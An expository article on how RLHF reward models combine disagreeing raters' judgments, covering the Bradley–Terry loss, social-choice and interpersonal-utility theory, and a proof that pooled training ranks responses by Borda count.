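# Aggregating human preferences across people in learned reward models

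## How many people's ratings become one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. A language model first learns only to continue text taken from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula for helpful and safe behavior, but people can look at two answers and say which is better. RLHF turns many such judgments into a numerical target by training a reward model, a function that gives each prompt-response pair a single number, to predict which responses people prefer.

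The judgments come from raters, whom much of the literature calls annotators or labelers. There are usually dozens or more, and they often disagree. Since the reward model gives each response only one score, the fitting procedure has to combine their conflicting judgments somehow, even if nobody chose how.

### From prompts to a trained policy

OpenAI built its InstructGPT models with the method of Ouyang and colleagues, following the usual sequence. The team began with GPT-3, an existing language model. Raters wrote examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the raters themselves, and the team trained GPT-3 further on these examples to get a reasonable starting model.

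Next they took about 33,000 prompts, sampled four to nine responses to each, and asked a rater to rank them. Each ranking implies pairwise comparisons, or judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. They fitted the reward model to these comparisons. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced so that it output one number instead of word probabilities.

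The last stage used no new human labels. The starting model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring responses became more probable. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. After training, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

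Two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the idea work at scale on Atari games and simulated robots, with contractors watching pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picking the better one. The team found comparisons easier for people than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, with raters picking the best of four continuations or summaries. The team had tried absolute scores in early experiments, but people could not give fine-grained ones consistently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon,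 Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used pairs instead of fours, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach from summaries to instructions of almost any kind.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model then assumes

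P(a rater prefers B to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives nearly one. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' points to predict how often one beats the other.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. For each comparison, with winner w and loser l, the logistic loss is

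loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l)))),

and the reward model's parameters are whatever minimises the sum of this quantity over the whole dataset. The loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and large when the scores point the wrong way.

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 80 of them choose B. If d is the gap r(B) − r(A), the average loss is 0.8 × ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.2 × ln(1 + exp(d)). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.8, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.8, which gives d = ln 4, or about 1.39. The average loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 when there is no gap. A gap of 3, which predicts that 95% of raters prefer B, raises the loss to 0.65, nearly as high as with no gap, because each of the 20 raters who chose A now adds a large loss. Only when the raters are unanimous does no finite gap minimize the loss. If all 100 choose B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows,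 unless an extra penalty on large scores stops it.

The difference between two scores therefore determines the predicted odds that a rater prefers one response to the other, while a single score has no meaning on its own. Adding 10 to both r(A) and r(B) leaves their difference unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change either. Since raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the scores would fit the comparisons equally well if every prompt had its own added constant. Developers pick a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their raters' example answers.

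### Training the policy against the score

A policy trained only to raise its score tends to drift into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a response y to a prompt x, the policy π receives

r(x, y) − λ ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π₀ is the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model had training data.

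*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ). A constant added to every score cancels here as well, but the penalty strength λ does not. Engineers tune λ to keep the text sensible, but it also controls how far the larger group's preferences crowd out the smaller group's. Take the two responses above, and let the starting model be equally likely to give either. With λ = 1, the gap of ln 4 makes the policy choose B 80% of the time, which matches the split among raters. With λ = 0.25, the odds become 256 to one in favor of B, and a 60–40 split among raters would become roughly 84–16. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the effect goes in the same direction. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors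 in combining preferences which look minor in the reward model can grow when the policy trains against it.

### Disagreement as noise and disagreement as conflict

The 20 raters who chose A may have made a mistake, or the two responses may have been close enough that their choice could have gone either way. On this reading, there is a true ranking, each comparison is a noisy measurement of it, and pooling many comparisons averages out the noise. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the implicit view behind the standard method, which treats raters as interchangeable. Some evidence supports this view. Ziegler and his co-authors knew exactly what they were looking for, but agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. Christiano and colleagues accounted for error in their formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

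The other reading is that the 20 really did want something different. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a hypothetical case in which a company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most customers are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gets slightly better answers, but poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college.

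The logistic loss gives the same result whether raters disagree with one another or are each inconsistent. For example, every rater in one population might pick B over A four times out of five, while in another population four raters in five always pick B and the fifth always picks A. Each population produces about 80 votes for B in 100, which gives a fitted reward gap of about ln 4. The loss has no term for who made each comparison. In pooled training, developers fit one reward model to all the comparisons together, so the rater's identity becomes what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the model.

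Agreement rates do not distinguish the two cases either. Two raters drawn at random would agree 68% of the time in both populations, so the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues report for their raters is consistent with either case. Asking the same person the same question again would distinguish them, because people in the first population would contradict themselves about a third of the time and people in the second never would. This check is impossible when each question is asked only once, and most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had a single rater because of cost.

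Some datasets include several judgments of the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels in two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which together cover about 22,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Leaving aside cases where all raters were indifferent or nearly so, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these split cases and assigned one or more causes to each. Differing tastes in length appeared in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in one of the responses appeared in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like taste or an unclear prompt. However, the researchers inferred these causes themselves, and three of them agreed only moderately when they independently classified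 the same cases.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) take the case for conflict further with a small study in Malaysia. One Malaysian may reasonably give the country's year of independence as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another as 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty participants marked responses as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. In 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two of the three responses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two responses cannot record. Its claim that approvals follow cultural or regional lines depends on the participants' written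 reasons.

Neither reading covers the possibility that the rater had no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, then answered differently when asked again months later. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data they studied, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They consider the noise reading reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views about it, and the rating task does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions, but questions of political neutrality, harm or tone often will not. Pooled training handles both kinds of comparison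 identically.

In practice, reward scores only faintly reflect disagreement among raters. If raters split evenly between two responses, the gap between their scores should be zero. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on their two datasets and found that the gap was about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when every individual label counted as its own training example. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer contested questions as though they were settled.

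### Comparisons among other training signals

Comparisons are not the only human input. Halpern and colleagues also list demonstrations, numerical ratings, critiques and written feedback, and developers now have AI models do some of the judging. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses according to a written list of principles. People still have to agree on the principles, and somebody or something has to decide what happens when two of them conflict. Even in the InstructGPT project, the raters followed instructions written by the researchers, so the scores reflected the researchers' preferences as well as the raters' own.

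A developer who fits one score to many people's judgments has therefore answered three questions, usually without asking them.

The ratings for InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues say they do not claim these were the right people to ask.

The fitted reward gap between two answers depends on the share of people who prefer each one, not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 80% of the college chatbot's customers prefer an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant. The fitted gap is then ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, whether the other 20% are mildly curious about the grant or could not attend college without it.

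Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the standard loss combines people's ratings by ranking responses according to Borda count, a voting rule that few developers would say they chose.

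## Can one person's preferences be measured against another's?

The fitted reward gap leaves out how much people care, so one apparent remedy is to measure what each person gains or loses and average the results. Economists use "utility" for a number that represents how much a person prefers an outcome. Suppose response B gives 80% of a chatbot's users 1 more unit of utility than response A, and A gives the other 20% 10 more units than B. Average utility is then higher for A by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, although four in five users would vote for B.

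Suppose all of the minority's utilities are divided by 10. These users would still rank every response as before and accept and refuse the same gambles, so the new numbers describe them just as well as the old ones. But their gain from A falls to 1, and the average now favors B by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Any divisor above 2.5 makes the average favor B. The developer could not determine which set of numbers is correct by collecting more data on what these users prefer. Choosing between them requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's gain or level of utility is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's.

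### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The economist John Harsanyi's dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) defines the two basic kinds of utility. Ordinal utilities show only the order of a person's preferences. If someone prefers B to A and A to C, the utilities 3, 2, 1 for B, A and C represent this ranking as well as 300, 2, 1 do. With cardinal utilities, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful, at least for that one person.

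John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get cardinal utilities from a person's choices between lotteries. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the method with fruit. If Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, a banana gets a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Her utility for a strawberry is the probability p at which she is indifferent between getting the strawberry for certain and a lottery that yields a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. If p is 0.5, the strawberry lies halfway between the other two. If she would swap the strawberry for the lottery even when the chance of a banana is only 10%, its utility is at most 0.1, close to the coconut's.

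The method works if Ann's preferences satisfy four axioms. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she prefers one lottery to another and that one to a third, she also prefers the first to the third (transitivity). Mixing the same extra lottery into two others does not change which of them she prefers (independence). No outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it decides her choice (continuity). According to expected utility theory, her utility for any lottery then equals the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and she prefers the lottery with the higher average.

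The banana and the coconut were arbitrary endpoints. If Ann's scale ran from lemons to grapes instead, every new utility would be

u_new = k × u_old + m, with k > 0.

The average for each lottery changes in the same way, so both scales predict the same choices for Ann. Other changes to the scale alter the predictions. If the strawberry has utility 0.5, Ann is indifferent between it and an even chance of a banana or a coconut. Squaring all her utilities lowers the strawberry to 0.25 but leaves the gamble at 0.5, which wrongly predicts that she takes the gamble. Her choices therefore determine the relative sizes of differences in utility, but not the unit or the zero.

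Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature, but whichever of two rises is larger in Celsius is also larger in Fahrenheit. But if Ann and Bob each own a thermometer with homemade markings, and nobody can put the two in the same room, nobody can tell how a ten-degree rise on hers compares with a one-degree rise on his.

### What each kind of comparison permits

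In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, using only those rankings, can meet four conditions. The rule must work for any combination of rankings, and it must put x above y whenever everyone does. The group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, there can be no dictator whose preferences always prevail. Majority voting on each pair, for example, can put x above y, y above z, and z above x, which is not a ranking.

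Amartya Sen extended Arrow's impossibility result in 1970. He let the rule use everyone's cardinal utilities, but required the group ranking to stay the same whenever anyone's scale gets a new unit or a new zero. The impossibility remains because, under Arrow's independence condition, a rule that ranks x against y can use only each person's utilities for x and y, and a change of unit and zero can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, utilities of 0 and 1 can become 0 and 10, or 5 and 5.1. The size of the gap therefore adds no information to the person's ranking. A developer can get past this by comparing utilities across people, or by violating independence and using other options to scale the gap between x and y.

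Economists specify how people's utilities can be compared by listing the changes to those utilities that must not affect the group's ranking. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) gives two such lists. In Arrow's setting, each person's utilities can undergo any increasing transformation separately. If utilities have a common unit, so that a gain of one means the same for every person, the only allowed changes are multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number and adding a separate constant for each person. Suppose a rule respects this second list and Arrow's independence condition, ignores people's names, and ranks x above y whenever x is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Caradonna and Raines adapt a 1977 argument to prove that the rule must rank options by the sum of utilities.

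A welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one score for the group, and the sum is one example. The Nash product multiplies people's utilities, each measured from a zero point. Max-min scores an option by the utility of whoever is worst off under it. To see what each function needs, we can add a third response to the example, C, which is a refusal to answer and has utility 0 for everyone. For the majority, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. For the minority, A is worth 12 and B is worth 2. The gaps between A and B are the same as before.

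The table shows which response wins under each rule, with A's score followed by B's. For the Nash product, it lists the geometric mean, which ranks the options the same way as the product and keeps the numbers small.

| Welfare function | Original utilities | Minority's utilities divided by 10 | Minority's utilities lowered by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A (3.2, 2.0) | B (1.04, 1.64) | A (2.9, 1.7) |
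| Nash product | B (1.64, 2.00) | B (1.04, 1.26) | A (1.60, 1.52) |
| Max-min | B (1, 2) | A (1, 0.2) | A (1, 0.5) |

All three columns represent the same preferences. The average ranks A and B differently when the minority's unit changes but not when their zero does, so it requires only a common unit. Dividing the minority's utilities by 10 multiplies the Nash product scores of A and B by the same number, which cannot change their order, but moving the zero can. The Nash product therefore requires a meaningful zero for each person, such as their utility if the chatbot gave no answer. Either change can reverse the max-min ranking because max-min compares how well off different people are.

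Harsanyi points out that comparing people's utility levels is separate from comparing differences in their utility. Someone deciding which friend should get a spare concert ticket compares how much each would gain, and need not know which friend is happier overall. John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members, at least in the version that uses utilities, requires comparing levels but not differences. However, anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and compares levels must also accept comparisons of differences. If Ann is as well off in one situation as Bob is in another, and the same holds for a second pair of situations, then the change in Ann's utility between her two situations equals the change in Bob's between his.

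### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi tried to derive the sum from weaker assumptions. His theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), has three premises. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does the group's ranking of lotteries. The third premise, a Pareto condition, connects the two. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum,

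W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant,

with positive weights. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the extra condition that makes the weights unique once everyone's scale is chosen: for each person there must be two lotteries between which that person alone has a preference.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a two-person proof that requires almost no mathematics. Ann and Bob each receive a piece of fruit, and both like bananas best and coconuts least. The group's utility is 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. Ann's own utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The unknown x is the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

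Two lotteries each depend on a fair coin toss. In the joint lottery, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both coconuts. In the split lottery, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann and Bob each have the same even chance of the better fruit in both lotteries, so by the Pareto condition the lotteries are equally good for the group. If the group's utility is x when both get the better fruit and 0 when both get coconuts, the joint lottery's expected group utility is x/2. The split lottery's is half the sum of the group's utility when only Ann gets the better fruit and its utility when only Bob does. So x equals that sum.

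Ann is indifferent between her apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob has a coconut either way, so the Pareto condition makes the group indifferent too. If w is the group's utility when Ann has a banana and Bob a coconut, the term for Ann is aw. The same steps give sv for Bob, where v is the group's utility when he has the banana. So x = aw + sv.

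The weights w and v depend on the endpoints chosen for Ann's and Bob's scales. If Ann's scale is stretched tenfold, her weight falls to a tenth and W stays the same. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, attributes to Sen, John Broome and John Weymark the objection that the weights are not meaningful because nobody can separate them from the utilities. In the chatbot example, the two groups disagree about responses A and B, so the Pareto condition does not apply between them, and any positive weights satisfy all three premises. The theorem therefore allows a ranking that favors either response.

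Sen and Weymark also question whether the quantities being added are the right ones. Expected utility theory concerns how a person ranks lotteries. As Karni and Weymark explain, any increasing transformation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represents the same ranking, if a lottery's utility no longer has to be the average of its outcomes' utilities. That requirement is a convenient way to represent the ranking. Suppose a person's well-being has its own natural quantity and the utility in Harsanyi's sum is its square root. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then score about 4.5 together, while a pair with 10 and 0 scores about 3.2, although the total well-being is the same. The theorem would then support giving priority to the worse off, rather than adding up well-being as Harsanyi intended.

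Harsanyi answered the charge that the weights are meaningless with an analogy to probability. A rational person facing uncertainty must act as if they assigned probabilities to events, even without objective grounds for them, and he argued that a rational and impartial person must likewise act as if they compared utilities. This is correct about consistency, but it doesn't help anyone choose the weights. Broome replies that well-being may have no quantity until people define one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report this reply and a similar one from Hilary Greaves. A warehouse worker can tell which of two boxes is bigger by trying them in a doorway, but "twice as big" has no meaning until someone chooses between length, area and volume. If well-being is like that, people are free to let expected utility define its quantities, and the sum of utilities is then the sum of well-being by definition.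 But other definitions are available. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, and their answers need not agree with those from gambles.

Other critics reject a premise. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when one of two people can have a benefit, and giving it to either is equally good, tossing a coin looks fairer than simply choosing one. The group cannot prefer the coin toss if its ranking satisfies the independence axiom. Mononen shows that dropping this axiom for cases where people's interests conflict has a surprising consequence. He studies groups that score an outcome with a whole set of weightings and keep the lowest result:

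W(x) = the minimum, over all weightings λ in the set, of λ₁u₁(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x).

If the set contains one weighting, this is Harsanyi's sum, and if it contains every possible weighting, it is max-min. Mononen proves that the group's ranking reveals both the weights and a common scale for everyone's utilities exactly when every transfer of utility between people would change the group's score in at least one situation. Under max-min, for example, the group's score follows Ann's utility while she is worse off and Bob's while he is, so they are equally well off at the point where it switches. Mixing any amount of max-min into the average also reveals the scale, but the pure utilitarian sum does not.

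The result is relevant to an old dispute about whether interpersonal comparisons can ever be observed, but it does not help much with building a reward model, because Mononen recovers comparisons from an existing group ranking and the developer is still trying to construct one.

### Scepticism, empathy and the zero-one rule

Lionel Robbins's classic sceptical argument, from 1932, is that people have direct access only to their own minds, so nobody can check whether Ann's satisfaction is greater than Bob's. Harsanyi thought that Robbins and other economists influenced by logical positivism had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. He attributed differences in what people get from the same resources to their genes, education and experience. In his model, a single function V(A, R), the same for everyone, gives a person's utility from their circumstances, A, and all such personal characteristics,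 R. An observer who estimates V can imagine being in Ann's position with Ann's tastes, then in Bob's position with Bob's tastes, and compare the two.

Nobody knows V, and Harsanyi expected errors, especially in judgments about people whose cultural and social background is very different from the observer's. He replied that a judgment can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He conceded that some questions may be impossible for anyone to answer, such as whether admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim. A developer who merges ratings from several countries would depend on the estimates that Harsanyi considered least reliable.

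Even perfect empathy might not be enough to compare preferences across people. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes how Harsanyi's observer takes on another person's preferences completely, then applies conversion ratios to express everyone's utilities in one unit, but those ratios are what is in dispute. Gandjour reviews two later proposals, one that replaces empathy with sympathy and another that assumes people would form the same preferences in the same circumstances, and finds that neither compares strengths of preference across people.

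In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) thinks that Robbins was right for the wrong reasons. He criticizes the view that a person's well-being consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. Taken literally, this view makes utility only a position in a ranking, so there is no inner quantity for an observer to detect. If utilities are ordinal, only the top and bottom of two people's rankings can be compared, and every other position is just intermediate. Cardinal utilities help only if they have a maximum and a minimum. Hausman argues that if they do, the only correct method is the zero-one rule, which sets the top of each person's scale at 1 and the bottom at 0. If two people's preferences are both entirely unsatisfied, neither person's can be less satisfied than the other's.

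This argument does not depend on fairness, and Hausman does not recommend the result. The scale covers everything a person has conceived of, so people who are good at imagining bliss are counted as worse off than people with less imagination. He takes such consequences as a reason to reject the view that well-being is preference satisfaction. Weintraub disputes this in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*. She denies that Hausman has shown the zero-one rule to be the only method. She adds that if a theory of well-being must deliver ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories fail too.

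Karni and Weymark defend nearly the same rule as a moral choice. Normalisation rescales each person's utilities by a fixed rule before combining them, and relative utilitarianism rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. Unlike Hausman, Karni and Weymark set the endpoints at each person's best and worst options among those under consideration. To measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another, they convert each into an equivalent lottery between that person's best and worst options, then take the difference in the probability of the best. They add one axiom of impartiality to Harsanyi's premises. If Ann prefers p to q exactly as strongly as Bob prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, Ann's gain times her weight must then equal Bob's loss times his, and since the gain and loss are equal, the weights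 must be too.

The result depends on treating Ann's gain and Bob's loss as equal, which Karni and Weymark acknowledge is a normative judgment. They follow Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that assuming people have an equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". They give three arguments for measuring preference strength this way, including its simplicity, and call all three contentious.

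In the chatbot example, suppose that A and B are the only options. Each user's scale then runs from 0 for the response they like less to 1 for the one they like more, so everyone's gap is 1. Relative utilitarianism becomes a majority vote, which B wins by 0.6. The result no longer reflects how strongly each user prefers one response to the other, and neither does the fitted reward gap.

Adding options lets the strength of preferences count again, but it can also change which of the existing options wins. Suppose an insulting response D is added, which the majority rates nine units below A and the minority places somewhere between A and B. The majority's scale now has to cover ten units, so their gap between A and B shrinks to 0.1 while the minority's remains 1. A now beats B by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12, although D is far behind both and nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Karni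 and Weymark acknowledge such reversals as a drawback that relative utilitarianism shares with the Borda rule. They happen because the rule measures the gap between A and B against other options. Arrow's independence condition forbids this, and violating that condition is how the rule avoids Sen's impossibility. When developers normalise rewards learned from different raters, the results likewise depend on which responses they include.

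### Units that come from outside the person

Another approach looks for an empirical unit that can measure everyone's preferences. Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest noticeable increment of pleasure in 1881, and Ng still defends a version of it in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, under this unit, a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same rise in income. For reward models, an open question is whether the randomness in people's choices can serve as such a unit.

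The most general version is the theory that Caradonna and Raines published in August 2026. Suppose each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus some function of everything else. An extra t dollars then raises anyone's utility by t, so a gain of t means the same for Ann as for Bob, the value of t dollars. Caradonna and Raines replace the dollars with any family of changes to the state of the world that add up, so that adding 2 units and then 3 is the same as adding 5. If a change of t units raises every person's utility by exactly t, the family is a common unit, and the utilities are interpersonally comparable. The comparison doesn't require access to anyone's mind, because the changes are defined without reference to preferences.

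A common unit does not always exist. Everyone must regard more of it as better, so at every point there must be some small change that everyone would welcome. With only A and B available, there is no such change, because any shift in probability towards one response makes one of the two groups worse off. Adding the refusal C, which everyone ranks last, makes many common units possible, but they give different comparisons between people.

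If the unit is the value of receiving A instead of a refusal, it equals 1 for each majority user and 12 for each minority user in the original utilities. The majority's preference for B over A then has a size of 1/1 = 1, and the minority's preference for A over B has a size of 10/12, or about 0.83, so the average favors B by about 0.63. If the unit is the value of receiving B instead of a refusal, it equals 2 for everyone. The majority's preference then has a size of 0.5 and the minority's 5, so the average favors A by 0.6. Both units are objective in Caradonna and Raines's sense, and both pass their test.

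When several units exist, economic or moral considerations outside the theory have to decide between them, but the theory narrows the choice. If people satisfy expected utility theory and their preferences are varied enough, the only rules that add up utilities in a common unit are weighted sums of expected utilities, the Nash product, and a family of rules in between. Relative utilitarianism is the special case in which everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and the unit is a move from the worst to the best. The Nash product uses a proportional unit, so doubling a person's distance from the worst outcome counts equally for everyone. Rules that had seemed to rest on different moral ideas all add up utilities in this way and differ only in the unit they use.

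Caradonna and Raines offer a test of whether a planner who trades one person's gains against another's does so consistently. They do not claim that their numbers measure what people feel. Their test is more than pooled training offers, because people who use pooled training never state a unit for comparing gains. But to apply the test, a developer would need to know how raters value lotteries over responses, which standard comparison data do not include.

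### Whether preferences are the right thing to add

All of these proposals take people's preferences as given and address how to combine them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to that starting point, arguing that a preference leaves out most of the content of the value behind it. If one rater picks an answer because it is honest and another picks it because it is short, the dataset records the same choice. They also doubt that a single scale can always represent a person's values, since some values may be incommensurable, meaning the person has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. In that case the completeness axiom fails, and the utilities that Harsanyi and his critics argue about do not exist for that person. Even where they exist, expected utility theory does not limit their content, so a consistent wish to humiliate others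 would enter the sum like any other preference.

Their arguments apply especially to raters. Matthew Adler, whose proposal Gandjour discusses, points out that satisfying a preference does not always contribute to a person's own well-being. A contractor who judges answers to a stranger's question, following a company's instructions, has very little at stake, so the strength of that contractor's preference is a poor measure of anybody's welfare in any unit.

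Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. People can agree on a rule against deceiving users without agreeing on how much deception matters to each of them, so this approach can often do without a common unit. Some of the comparability problem remains. If the negotiators disagree, someone has to decide whose objection counts for more. Any agreement they reach is likely to reflect what each side would be left with if the talks failed, and that fallback is a zero point of the kind the Nash product requires.

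## The voting rule inside the standard training loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pooled training follows Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda introduced in France in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. The candidate with the most points wins. In pooled training, the raters are the voters and the possible responses to a prompt are the candidates. A response's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

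### Five raters and three responses

Suppose five raters compare responses A, B and C, and each rater's choices follow a fixed ranking. Three of them rank A first, B second and C third. The other two rank B first, C second and A third. A gets three votes against B and three against C, for a total of 6 points. B gets two votes against A and five against C, for a total of 7. C gets 2 points, both against A.

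A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other response in a head-to-head comparison. It beats both B and C by 3 to 2. Borda count still ranks B first, because every rater puts B first or second and two raters put A last.

Pooled Bradley–Terry training also puts B first. If raters compare every pair equally often, the loss is lowest when B scores about 0.31, A scores 0 and C scores −1.24. The table compares the raters' votes with the probabilities that these scores imply.

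| Comparison | Raters who choose the first response | Probability implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three fits are poor, and no other scores would match the votes. On a single scale, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The unanimous vote for B over C requires a very large gap. A is also preferred to B, so its gap over C should be even larger, but two raters prefer C to A. At the minimum of the loss, each response's errors sum to zero. A's vote shares against its two rivals add up to 120%, and so do the fitted 42% and 78%. For B both totals are 140%, and for C both are 40%.

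The fitted scores depend on the votes only through these totals. In a different group, two raters rank B, A, C, two rank A, B, C, and one ranks C, B, A. B beats A by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so B is the Condorcet winner. B, A and C again get 7, 6 and 2 points, so pooled training produces the same scores. A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell whether most raters would choose the top response over the runner-up.

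### Why the scores follow Borda

The general theorem assumes unlimited data, so that the vote shares are exact, and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often. P(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer response y to response z.

In the earlier example with 100 raters, the slope of the loss was σ(d) − 0.8, the predicted share minus the actual share. Raising r(y) widens the gap between y and all of its rivals at once, so the slope of the total loss with respect to r(y) is

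sum over rivals z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

At the minimum this slope must be zero for every response, which gives the first-order condition

sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over rivals z of P(y, z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score times the number of rivals. The left-hand side is the total that the fitted scores predict, so the condition is that the two totals match, as in the example.

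It remains to show that a response with a higher total also has a higher score. The sums for two responses cover slightly different sets of rivals, because no response competes with itself. Adding σ(r(y) − r(y)) = σ(0) = ½ to both sides removes this difference. The left-hand side is then the value at t = r(y) of one function that all the responses share,

f(t) = sum over all responses z of σ(t − r(z)).

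Every term of f increases with t, so f does too. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when its fitted score is higher. In the example, f is 1.7 at A's score, 1.9 at B's and 0.9 at C's. Each value is the response's points divided by five, plus a half.

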